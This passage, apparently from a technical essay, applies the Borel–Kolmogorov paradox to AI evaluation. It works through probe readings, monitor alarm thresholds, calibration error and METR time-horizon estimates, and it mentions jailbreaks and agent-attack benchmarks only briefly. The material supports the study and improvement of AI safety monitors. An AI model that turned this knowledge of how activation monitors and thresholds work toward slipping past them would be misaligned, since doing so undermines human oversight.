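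In adversarial testing, a person or program searches for inputs that make a model fail. Thind and colleagues ran their experiments on engineering problems with five to eight variables, not language models, but their conclusion that random tests don't bound failures at the points a search returns should carry over. If anything, the gap between the two could be larger for an attacker, who is deliberately looking for failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* likewise warns that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, can make rare failures much more common.

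The mutual singularity holds for only some searches. There are finitely many text prompts, so if each has positive probability under the input distribution, the correcting weights exist, but they may be useless in practice. If an attack returns a prompt whose probability under that distribution is 10⁻³⁰, a tester would need around 10³⁰ random prompts to expect to draw it once. A search over embeddings can return vectors that match no text, such as the soft prompts that Hu and colleagues optimised. If all ordinary inputs are text, these vectors have probability zero and no correcting weights exist, even though no boundary is involved.

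Sampling searches instead of inputs also seems to work for prompts. Thind and colleagues say their method works wherever a learned model helps choose something that people can check afterwards. A tester could take 300 random harmful requests, run the same automated attack on each, run the model once on each prompt the attack returns, and count the failures. This would estimate how often that attack succeeds on requests of that kind, without needing the probability of any one prompt.

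The estimate would depend on both the requests and the attack. Thind and colleagues show that if the problems come from a different distribution, the failure rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This bound assumes that the optimiser stays the same. Even changing the number of starting points can change what the optimiser returns, and they say that the results would then need to be certified again. An attacker can change methods at any time, and a stronger attack may find failing prompts for requests where the tested attack found none.

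## Exact activation readings and threshold crossings

A tester can set an invoice amount by editing the invoice, but the model computes an activation reading as it processes a prompt. To find the failure rate at a reading of 0, a tester normally runs many prompts and selects those with readings close to 0. (Researchers can also overwrite activations during a run, but that tests an altered model.) This selection conditions on the reading, so the failure rate can depend on how the tester defines the reading.

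### From a vector to one number

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its *activation vector*. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, recorded these vectors in three chat models at the last token before the reply. Each vector had 4,096 entries.

A *linear probe* reduces the activation vector a to one number, w · a + b. It multiplies each entry of a by a fixed weight from the list w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The weights usually come from training on labelled examples. A simpler method, the mass-mean probe described in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

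Suppose for now that b is 0 and w has length 1. The reading s is then the *projection* of the activation a onto w. It is given by s = L · c, where L is the length of a and c is the cosine of the angle between a and w.

The condition s = 0 constrains only one of 4,096 dimensions, so prompts on unrelated subjects, with very different failure rates, can share that reading. The failure rate at s = 0 is therefore a weighted average of r(x) over a level set, as is the failure rate at $5,000.

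### Two readings with the same zero

Some evaluators report the projection s of the activation onto the probe's direction. Others divide s by the activation's length L and report the cosine similarity, c = s/L. Since L is positive, s = 0 and c = 0 are the same event, which occurs exactly when the activation is perpendicular to the probe's direction.

In this invented example, half of all activations have length 1 and half have length 3, and length is independent of direction. The model fails on 10% of the prompts with short activations and 50% of those with long ones.

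Conditioning on the cosine gives 30%:

1. The cosine depends only on the direction, so it has the same density at 0 for both lengths. Call that density d.
2. The window |c| ≤ ε contains a share of about 2εd of the short activations and the same share of the long ones.
3. Both lengths get a weight of 1/2, and the failure rate is (10% + 50%)/2 = 30%.

Conditioning on the projection gives 20%:

1. For an activation of length L, |s| ≤ ε means |c| ≤ ε/L.
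2. The window therefore contains about 2εd of the short activations but only 2εd/3 of the long ones.
3. The weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the failure rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%.

We can also calculate the rates for finite windows if we assume that all directions in the 4,096 dimensions are equally likely. The cosine then closely follows a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 1/64.

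| ε | Failure rate, projection within ε of 0 | Failure rate, cosine within ε of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 20.4% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 20.0% | 30% |

Narrowing the windows moves the two rates further apart. The widest projection window contains nearly all the short activations and 71% of the long ones, so it filters out few activations.

This is another case where dividing a feature by something that varies between inputs changes the gradient weight. The gap shrinks if the lengths vary less. With lengths of 0.9 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 3, the projection would give 28%.

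Differences in activation length between models are harmless if the tester keeps the models separate. Sun and colleagues found a 20-fold difference in average activation length between model families, but within any one model this difference is only a constant factor. If the tester pools readings from different models, the failure rate at 0 can depend on whether the readings are cosines or projections. For example, if one model has activations of length 1 and fails 10% of the time, and another has activations of length 20 and fails 50% of the time, the pooled failure rate at 0 is 30% by cosine and about 12% by projection.

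### Cosines in actual probes

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* also uses a cosine-based probe. Its score is the activation's cosine similarity to the average positive example minus its cosine similarity to the average negative example. This score is a projection divided by L, although the paper contrasts it with a projection. The projection is onto a fixed vector, the difference between the two averages after each is scaled to length 1. If the two averages are equally long, this vector points in the same direction as the mass-mean probe's weights. The two probes then have a score of 0 on exactly the same prompts, but their failure rates at 0 can differ, as in the example.

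A trained probe's constant b usually breaks this coincidence, because when b is nonzero, w · a + b = 0 does not mean that the activation a is perpendicular to w. The tester can restore the coincidence by first subtracting from every activation a reference vector m with w · m = −b. The relevant length is then that of a − m.

The cosine also depends on how the activations are scaled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) divides each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation before applying a probe. If the probe's weights are rescaled to match, the projection stays the same, but the lengths and cosines change. The paper compares probe directions from two related models and finds that cosines without this scaling are unstable, ranging from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the data for one model. It attributes this to a few coordinates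 with very large values.

The same scaling can change a failure rate at a cosine of 0. Suppose the prompts at a projection of 0 are of two kinds, weighted equally under the projection. Apart from the probe's direction, their activations have two coordinates, (10, 1) for the first kind and (10, 3) for the second. The failure rates are again 10% for the first kind and 50% for the second.

- The projection gives 30.0%.
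- The unscaled cosine multiplies each weight by the activation's length. The large first coordinate makes the lengths nearly equal, at 10.05 and 10.44, so the rate is 30.4%.
- Dividing the first coordinate by 10 changes the activations to (1, 1) and (1, 3), with lengths of 1.41 and 3.16. The scaled cosine gives 37.6%.

All three readings are 0 on the same prompts.

### Other values, and other scales

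Except at 0, an exact projection and an exact cosine describe different events, just as exact gaps in dollars and in per cent do. A projection of 0.03 means a cosine of 0.03 for an activation of length 1, but 0.01 for one of length 3.

The difference can still mislead testers. In the example with lengths 1 and 3, failure depends only on length, so the failure rate is 30% at every cosine. But the failure rate rises with the projection, from 20% at 0 to 35% at 0.03 and 49% at 0.05, because short activations rarely have projections that large. A tester who plotted this curve might conclude that failure depends on the probe's direction. The curve would correctly forecast failure rates for prompts from the same distribution, but only because the projection carries information about length.

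Many probes convert the logit, w · a + b, into a probability. For a single reading this is a harmless relabelling, but the choice of scale can matter when a monitor averages over several tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's activations at every token. One option in the paper is to average the logits of recent tokens and then convert the average into a probability. Another monitor could convert each logit first and then average the probabilities.

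With two tokens, the average logit is 0 exactly when the average probability is 50%, since both require one logit to be the negative of the other. But near a probability p, a small change in the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. A narrow window on the average probability therefore covers a range of logits proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives more weight to pairs of extreme scores.

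Suppose that, at an average logit of 0, half the cases have two tokens at 50% and a failure rate of 10%. The other half have one token at 90%, one at 10%, and a failure rate of 50%. Conditioning on the average logit gives a failure rate of 30%. Conditioning on the average probability instead weights the two kinds of case by 1/0.25 = 4 and 1/0.09 = 11.1, which raises the failure rate to 39%. With three tokens, the two conditions can also select different cases. For example, logits of −1, −1 and 2 average 0, but the corresponding probabilities average 47% rather than 50%.

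### Being near a value and crossing it

A monitor that takes a reading at every token produces a curve over time. A tester may want to know the failure rate when the curve is exactly at some level a. Kac and Slepian studied this kind of question for random noise in 1959, and Meehan and Zhang use that study as an example of the paradox in physics.

Let the reading at time t be a smooth random curve s(t), and let v be its velocity, or rate of change, at time 0. Assume v has a standard normal distribution and is independent of s(0). Given that s(0) = a, what is the probability that v is greater than 1/2?

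Kac and Slepian considered two windows. The *vertical window* fixes the time and requires s(0) to be within ε of a. Velocity is independent of position, so this condition does not change the distribution of v, and the answer is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1/2, which is 0.31.

The *horizontal window* fixes the level a and requires the curve to reach it at some moment between −ε and 0. As ε shrinks, this condition also narrows to the event s(0) = a, but it gives a different answer.

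1. Over a short enough time, the curve is nearly a straight line, so it covers a distance of about |v|ε.
2. It reaches a during that time if, at time 0, it has passed a by no more than |v|ε. The probability of this is about p(a)|v|ε, where p is the density of s(0).
3. The factor p(a)ε is the same for every velocity and cancels. Each velocity therefore gets an extra weight of |v|.
4. With φ(v) for the standard normal density, the answer is the integral of vφ(v) from 1/2 upwards, divided by the integral of |v|φ(v) over all velocities. The first integral is φ(1/2) and the second is 2φ(0), so the ratio is exp(−1/8)/2, or about 0.44.

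Meehan and Zhang print 0.47 here, which seems to be a mistake. A velocity with variance 2 would give exp(−1/16)/2, or about 0.47, but then the vertical window would give 0.36, and they give 0.31. The distribution of slopes in Lindgren (2019), in *Gaussian integrals and Rice series in crossing distributions*, also supports 0.44. The slope at an upward crossing follows a Rayleigh distribution, for which the chance of exceeding 1/2 is exp(−1/8), or 0.88, and only half of all crossings are upward. (Meehan and Zhang's argument needs only that the two windows disagree, so the error doesn't affect it.)

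The conditioning variable for the vertical window is the reading s(0), while for the horizontal window it is the time since the curve last crossed a. If the crossing was recent, this time is roughly the distance from a divided by the velocity.

### Counting crossings or counting moments

Meehan and Zhang think a physical fact favours the horizontal window in this case. The process is *ergodic*, which roughly means that frequencies in one long record match the probabilities. Kac and Slepian showed, as Lindgren explains, that the horizontal-window probability equals the long-run frequency over crossings. In a very long record, the velocity would be above 1/2 at 44% of the crossings of a.

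Meehan and Zhang say that only the horizontal window matches the long-run frequencies, which seems too strong. Someone could check the record at regular times and keep the moments when the reading was within ε of a. For small ε, about 31% of those moments would have a velocity above 1/2, and this is also a long-run frequency. Fast crossings are overrepresented in the list of crossings in proportion to |v|, but each one spends only about 2ε/|v| within ε of a, so the two effects cancel in the moments sampled by time. The vertical window therefore gives the frequency over time, while the horizontal window gives the frequency over crossings.

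Suppose an agent fails exactly when its reading is rising faster than 1/2. One engineer logs the reading at a fixed step of every run and then picks out the runs in which that reading was very close to a. Another uses an alarm that logs the run whenever the reading rises through a.

| Cases in the log | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Reading near a at the fixed step | 31% |
| Reading near a at the fixed step, and rising | 62% |
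| Every crossing of a, up or down | 44% |
| Upward crossings only, when the alarm fires | 88% |

Both engineers could describe their result as the failure rate when the reading equals a, but one would report 31% and the other 88%. The rise from 31% to 62% comes from leaving out falling readings, which changes the event. The paradox accounts only for the rise from 62% to 88%, which comes from the window.

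Real monitors take a reading at each token, so their readings jump between values. Alfano and colleagues flag a conversation at the first token that scores above the threshold. A jump from below a level to above it has positive probability, so the ratio formula gives the failure rate given an alarm without taking a limit. Crossings still give extra weight to fast changes, because a large jump is more likely than a small one to pass over any given level. The alarm log is therefore good for estimating the failure rate when an alarm fires, but not the failure rate at a fixed token with a reading near the threshold.

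The failure rate also depends on whether the log keeps only the first alarm in each run. Suppose half of all runs cross the threshold once and fail 10% of the time, and the other half cross it nine times and fail 50% of the time. The failure rate is 30% if only first alarms count, and (1 × 10% + 9 × 50%)/10 = 46% if every alarm counts separately.

A similar problem arises in measuring how long a reading stays above a threshold. Lindgren, Podgórski and Rychlik (2020), in *Effective computations of joint excursion times for stationary Gaussian processes*, note that the interval containing a fixed moment tends to be longer than a typical interval, an effect called the inspection paradox. If half of a monitor's alarm episodes last one minute and half last nine, the average episode lasts five minutes. But an operator who checks at a random moment during an alarm will find an episode that lasts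 8.2 minutes on average. No event here has probability zero, so the difference depends only on whether the operator averages over episodes or over moments during alarms.

### Thresholds and ties

Studies of probes usually report what happens above a threshold. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that their monitor flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. The monitor then detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, while a second language model that read the text detected 72.7%.

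If the monitor sometimes raises alarms, the range above its threshold has positive probability, so the paradox doesn't arise. In the example with lengths 1 and 3, a projection above 0 and a cosine above 0 are the same event. It contains half the short activations and half the long ones, and the failure rate is 30% whichever reading the tester uses. The two readings give different rates only at the boundary, where the value is exactly 0.

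In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) sets a threshold by taking the highest score from each of a set of independent harmless cases, sorting these scores, and choosing one of them. Only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alarm. With 100 cases and a false-alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the second-highest score. If new harmless cases come from the same distribution, we can be 95% confident that at most 4.66% of them will exceed it. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, a threshold with a 10% budget caused false alarms in 18.7% of cases.

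The false-alarm budget also has to be set either per reading or per task. Gao calculates that if each reading of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent readings have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

The threshold is one of the recorded scores, so at least one recorded case equals it exactly. If scores are continuous, a new case has probability zero of equaling the threshold, so it makes no difference whether the alarm fires at the threshold or only above it. If scores are rounded, the choice can matter a lot. For example, if 4% of harmless cases score above 0.90 and another 3% score exactly 0.90, a threshold of 0.90 gives a false-alarm rate of 4% when the alarm fires only above it and 7% when the alarm also fires at it. Gao's guarantee is for alarms that fire only above the threshold. It allows for ties, which can only make it more conservative. An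 earlier version of Gao's code also raised alarms at the threshold, but no test score equaled it, so correcting the rule changed no decisions.

Ties also affect the AUROC, a common measure of a probe's quality. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. A probe that gave every input the same score would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5.

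The failure rate among tied readings depends on the rounding, as it did for payments and limits. If software stores the readings in the length example to two decimal places, about 17% of prompts have a projection of 0.00, and these prompts fail 20.1% of the time. About 25% have a cosine of 0.00, and these fail 30% of the time.

An operator deciding whether to move a threshold needs the failure rate at an exact reading. Gao describes choosing a threshold either as maximizing detections within a limit on false alarms or as weighing benefits against harms. Suppose catching a failure does three times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Lowering the threshold slightly is then worthwhile if more than 1/4 of the newly flagged inputs are failures. For a small enough change, that share is close to the failure rate at the threshold.

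In the length example with a threshold of 0, the failure rate at the threshold is 30% for the cosine and 20% for the projection, so an operator should lower the threshold slightly if they use the cosine but not if they use the projection. The two monitors currently raise the same alarms, but a slightly lower threshold would add different prompts to each, and a smaller share of the prompts added by the projection would have long activations.

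## What finite data can show about the rate at an exact value

An operator who picks the cosine over the projection has settled what "the failure rate at a reading of 0" means, but still has to estimate that rate from a finite log. This problem is separate from the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. In the payment example, more data would not make the difference window and the ratio window agree, because they measure different rates. Once the evaluator fixes the conditioning variable, there is only one rate to estimate, and more data usually helps. How much it helps depends on what the evaluator is willing to assume about nearby values.

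### Window width and sample size

Suppose a feature T is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an evaluator with 10,000 logged runs wants the failure rate at T = 0.5. A window of width 0.001 around that value holds about 10 runs. If none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in the window is still 26%, because 10 runs would all pass about 5% of the time at that rate (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

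Wider windows hold more runs. The table assumes that no run in the window failed.

| Width | Runs in the window | Upper bound on the window's average | Upper bound at exactly 0.5, given a slope limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 25% |

A width of 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.3%, but the bound applies to the average failure rate between 0.45 and 0.55. An agent that always fails between 0.49985 and 0.50015, and nowhere else, has an average failure rate of 0.3% over the wider interval and a failure rate of 100% at 0.5.

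The last column rules such agents out by assuming that the failure rate never changes by more than 1 percentage point when T changes by 0.01. Runs in a window of width w are w/4 from its centre on average, so the failure rate at the centre can exceed the window's average by at most w/4. The best width is then about 0.035, which gives a bound of 1.7%. If the failure rate could change ten times as fast, the best width would be about 0.011 and the bound 5.5%. The evaluator has to get the slope limit from somewhere other than these runs. (Continuity alone doesn't supply one, since a continuous failure rate can rise from 0 to 1 and fall back within any width.)

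The choice of scale also affects estimates from windows of finite width. Relabelling T leaves the limit unchanged but changes which values count as equally far from the centre. For example, if T is spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the failure rate at T = t is t/4, the rate at 1 is 25%. The window from 0.5 to 1.5 extends equally far in both directions and gives 25%. The window from 0.5 to 2 extends by a factor of 2 in both directions, which makes it symmetric on a log scale, and gives about 31%. A factor of 1.1 gives 25.1%. Evaluators with little data need wide windows, so the choice of scale affects them most.

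### What no method can guarantee

A statistical guarantee is *distribution-free* if it holds for every possible distribution of inputs and outcomes. It can't rely on a slope limit, because for any limit, some distributions exceed it.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) studies guarantees of this kind for prediction sets, ranges meant to contain a new case's outcome. In its example, a doctor tells a patient to expect a drop in blood pressure of 10–15 mmHg. *Marginal coverage* of 95% means that such statements are right at least 95% of the time, averaged over patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for everyone else. *Conditional coverage* of 95% requires them to be right at least 95% of the time at almost every exact combination of age, history and symptoms.

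Marginal coverage is easy to get. Conformal prediction achieves it by adding a margin to the model's predictions, based on a high percentile of measured errors. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, this works even if the model is terrible, though the margin will then be wide.

Barber and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work showing that any method with distribution-free conditional coverage produces prediction sets of infinite expected length at almost every input of probability zero.

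1. Take any distribution and any such input x. Choose a window around x that is so small that the data will almost certainly miss it. If its probability is 10⁻⁷, for example, 10,000 runs all miss it 99.9% of the time.
2. Change the outcomes inside the window to some far-off number, and leave everything else alone.
3. The data almost certainly look the same as before, so the method almost certainly returns the same set at x.
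4. The window has positive probability, so the guarantee applies inside it. The set therefore has to contain the far-off number about 95% of the time.
5. This is true of every number, however large, so the expected length is infinite.

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies confidence intervals for a conditional mean, which is the failure rate when the outcome is pass/fail. The intervals only have to contain the true rate at a randomly drawn input 95% of the time, which is a weaker requirement than 95% coverage at each exact input. Even so, if no exact input has positive probability, distribution-free intervals can't shrink to zero width as the amount of data grows, unless the outcomes involve essentially no randomness.

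Two hypothetical agents can have different failure rates at every exact value of T and still produce logs that look the same. The first fails 10% of the time at every value. For the second, we divide the scale into a huge number of tiny cells and mark 10% of them at random. This agent always fails in marked cells and never fails elsewhere. If no two runs land in the same cell, about 10% of either agent's runs fail, in no particular pattern.

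For the second agent, the true rate at a new input is either 0% or 100%, and the evaluator can't tell which from the log. If the interval left out 100% more than half the time, it would miss the true rate in more than half of the marked cells, which is more than 5% of all inputs. So at least half the time, the interval must run from 0% to 100%. The first agent's log looks the same, so its intervals must be just as wide, no matter how many runs the evaluator collects.

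Finite data can show more when failures are rare. If the overall failure rate is 1%, at most 5% of inputs can have a failure rate above 20%, because otherwise the overall rate would exceed 1%. So at least 95% of inputs have a failure rate between 0% and 20%, however the rate varies across inputs. But more data doesn't narrow this range, and the range may not hold for a particular value that someone has picked out.

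Lee and Barber also show that knowing the input distribution doesn't improve their lower bound, so the same bound applies to a tester who wrote the program that generates the inputs and to one who only has logs.

Repeated values help because two runs in the same cell always agree for the second agent but disagree 18% of the time for the first. Lee and Barber find that intervals can shrink when M, the number of values that make up most of the probability, is much smaller than the square of the number of runs, n. The smallest possible width is then roughly proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). This is because, as in the birthday problem, repeats start to appear when n is around √M, long before most values have occurred once. For a million equally likely amounts in whole cents, that is around 1,000 runs. For 10⁹⁰ equally likely prompts, it would be around 10⁴⁵ runs, although real traffic is much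 more concentrated.

The other way to get intervals that shrink as runs are added is to use a known limit on how steeply the failure rate changes. According to Lee and Barber, such a limit allows intervals with a width proportional to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of runs and d is the number of features. With one feature, halving the width takes eight times as many runs. With 4,096 features, such as the entries of an activation vector, it takes 2^4,098 times as many. The same result isn't possible when the degree of smoothness is unknown, so the evaluator has to assume a limit and can't rely on the data to supply it.

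These results concern inputs that arrive at random. A tester who can set T to exactly 0.5 and sees no failures in 1,000 runs gets the 0.3% bound at that exact value without assuming a slope limit. The bound applies to whatever distribution the tester chose for the rest of the input. An evaluator studying an activation reading usually can't set the reading to an exact value.

### Guarantees for windows and groups

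Since exact conditional coverage is out of reach, Barber and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use prediction sets with 99.5% marginal coverage, so that errors make up at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if every error falls in a single group of the minimum size, the error rate there is at most 0.5/10 = 5%. But sets with 99.5% coverage can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of dissimilar patients. Useful guarantees become possible if the groups are restricted, for instance to patients within some distance of a given point, which requires a metric.

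In *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) show that most relaxed guarantees in recent work have a common form. The evaluator chooses a family of weightings over inputs in advance, and the method limits the weighted error rate for each of them. With fixed bins, each weighting covers only one bin, so every bin needs enough data. Another approach adds random noise to the new input and gives a guarantee conditional on the noisy copy. In a 2025 method by Gibbs and colleagues, the evaluator chooses a set of functions and gets exact guarantees for their linear combinations, but only approximate ones for richer families.

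Lee and Ren's method limits the typical size of the local error rate, such as its root mean square, across the whole family of local windows. The guarantee holds exactly for any sample size. If the root mean square is at most 10%, then at most a quarter of the windows can have an error rate above 20%, since (0.1/0.2)² = 1/4. If only the plain average were at most 10%, up to half of them could. In simulations where ordinary conformal prediction already worked well locally, the method's sets were about as wide as the ordinary ones, despite the stronger guarantee.

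These guarantees are valid, but each applies to a window, a bin or a weighted average. An evaluator who quotes one as a guarantee at an exact value is again assuming that the failure rate doesn't change much inside the window.

### Calibration at an exact confidence

Calibration runs into the same difficulty, because it compares each exact forecast with how often the predicted outcome then happens. For a monitor that forecasts failures, the usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

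ECE = average of | P(failure | forecast) − forecast |.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example in which a tiny change to the forecasts has a huge effect on the ECE. Here it is with failures as the outcome:

1. There are two equally common inputs, a and b. The model never fails on a and always fails on b.
2. A monitor forecasts 50% for both. Half of the inputs with that forecast fail, so the ECE is 0.
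3. Now the monitor forecasts 49.9% for a and 50.1% for b. Given a forecast of 49.9%, the failure rate is 0%, and given 50.1%, it is 100%. The gap is 0.499 in both cases, so the ECE is 0.499.

The ECE approaches 1/2 as the change in the forecasts shrinks, but it is 0 when the forecasts don't change. This jump occurs because the change splits one level set into two. Relabelling couldn't cause it, because relabelling doesn't change the level sets.

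The ECE of 0.499 reflects a real problem, because the new forecasts contain information that their stated probabilities don't convey. Suppose an operator blocks a payment only if its failure probability is above 75%. An operator who takes the forecasts at face value blocks nothing, and half the payments fail. An operator who had noticed that a forecast of 50.1% always means failure would block exactly the payments that would fail. Gopalan and Hu bound the loss from trusting the forecasts instead of using them as well as possible. Across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest such loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE.

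With finite data, though, the ECE can make a perfect forecaster look much worse than one who ignores the inputs. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them exactly almost surely never gives the same forecast twice. The observed failure rate at each forecast is then based on a single case, so it is 0% or 100%, and the measured ECE is at least 1/3 and averages about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 50% has a measured ECE of only about 0.004 with 10,000 cases.

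Comparing averages within bins avoids relying on single cases, but the result can depend on where the bin boundaries fall. With an odd number of equal bins, such as nine, predictions of 49.9% and 50.1% share the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0, which indicates perfect calibration, but an even number, such as ten, separates them at 50% and raises the binned ECE to 0.499, which indicates very poor calibration.

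*Smooth calibration error* avoids sharp boundaries. Gopalan and Hu start from another way of writing the ECE, as the largest possible average of

w(forecast) × (outcome − forecast),

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and w can be any function with values between −1 and 1. In the example, the largest average comes from a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at a forecast of 50%. Smooth calibration error allows only functions with a slope of at most 1. Such a function can change by at most 0.002 between 49.9% and 50.1%, so the error is at most 0.0005. In general, moving the forecasts by an average distance of d changes the smooth error by at most 2d.

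Hartline and colleagues split the forecasts into two bins, square the total error in each, and average the result over all boundaries between 0 and 1. Only 0.2% of the boundaries separate 49.9% from 50.1%, so moving a forecast from one to the other has little effect on the score. A forecaster also minimizes the expected score by reporting the true probabilities. They prove that none of the earlier calibration measures they examined fully had this property, because a forecaster could lower the score by always forecasting the overall rate.

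Both replacements measure the distance between two forecasts by their difference, which may be the wrong metric for rare failures. Suppose a monitor forecasts 0.1% for half the inputs and 1% for the other half, but the true rates are reversed. Every forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, yet the monitor's smooth calibration error is only about 0.00004. Measuring distance between the logs of the forecasts instead would put the two groups much further apart.

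### Success at an exact task length

METR's 50% time horizon also depends on a success rate at an exact value. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write p(t) for an AI's average success rate on tasks that take a human exactly time t. They assume p(t) falls steadily as t rises, since otherwise it could equal 50% at several values of t.

Human time is a single conditioning variable, so measuring it in minutes or log minutes makes no difference to p(t), and the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox doesn't arise. The problem is a shortage of data, because the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks to cover everything from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. METR published a new version in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According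 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. The curve-fitting analyses discussed here used earlier data.

METR's 1.1 analysis estimates the rate at a precise length from few tasks by assuming that the log-odds of success fall linearly as the log of task length rises. Every task then affects the estimate at every length, including lengths very different from its own.

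Results at other task lengths can shift the estimated 50% horizon in odd ways. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six samples between two and four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. METR (2026) found a stranger case with Claude Opus 4.6. When the analyst changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply.

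METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One alternative was the average success rate on tasks within a factor of two of the given length, the same kind of window as the one from 0.5 to 2 around 1. When METR used each method to predict results on task families left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. The stronger assumption of a shared slope did better than the more flexible fits, presumably because there was too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

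Nguyen and Fithian keep the shared slope but replace the straight line with a flexible curve that is common to all the AIs. Their model predicts held-out results better overall, and its curve is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

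A flat curve also makes the horizon hard to estimate. Suppose an AI's true success rate falls from 52% at 2 minutes to 48% at 30 minutes, in a straight line on the log scale. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes. If the estimated rates are all 2 points too high, the estimated horizon is 30 minutes, and if they are all 2 points too low, it is 2 minutes. In both cases, the estimated success rate at 8 minutes is off by only 2 points.

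The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's value because no valid timings were available. A task labelled "two hours" might take 40 minutes or six hours. Narrowing the window around two hours wouldn't remove this error, because it is in the labels. METR roughly estimates that correcting for it could lower the longest 50% horizons by around 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

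The uncertainty is worst at the top of the range, where tasks are scarce and more of the human completion times are guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the 1.1 task suite. The trend over time seems more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the analysis and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, but none tested whether stronger humans may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the result.

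Running the same tasks more often would do little to narrow these intervals. METR repeats each task, so it can separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts at the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tasks like these six times each, and the AI succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. The standard error of the average success rate is about 13.4 percentage points. A thousand attempts at each task would only reduce it to 12.9, because the main uncertainty is about which tasks are in the sample. Running sixty different tasks once each would take the same number of runs as the original design and reduce the standard error to 6.5 points.

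## Rules for choosing the window, and what a report must state

The tester in the payment example can't determine from extra runs whether to measure closeness in dollars or per cent. They need a rule for choosing, and people who have studied the paradox disagree about whether any rule could be the right one.

### Hearing only that X = Y

Meehan and Zhang quote Kolmogorov as calling conditional probability given an isolated null event "inadmissible". They also quote an objection from the statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld that someone who learns that X = Y still has to work out the distribution of X, even if no one has supplied a conditioning variable.

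This complaint seems fair. A tester who receives a payment marked "equals limit" has to form an opinion about it. But the tester knows that some process produced the mark. From the early work on the sphere, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* draws the rule that a null event may stand in for a real observation with positive probability, and that one should take the limit only after accounting for that observation.

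Suppose the tester thinks the software either marks payments within $100 of the limit or marks payments within about 1% of it, and considers these equally likely. Amounts and limits are uniform up to $10,000, as before.

1. The $100 rule marks 1.99% of all payments and the 1% rule marks 0.995%.
2. A mark is therefore twice as likely under the $100 rule, so seeing one raises the probability of that rule from 1/2 to 2/3.
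3. Marked payments fail 50% of the time under the $100 rule and 66.5% under the 1% rule. The tester should expect a failure with probability (2/3)(50%) + (1/3)(66.5%), or 55.5%.

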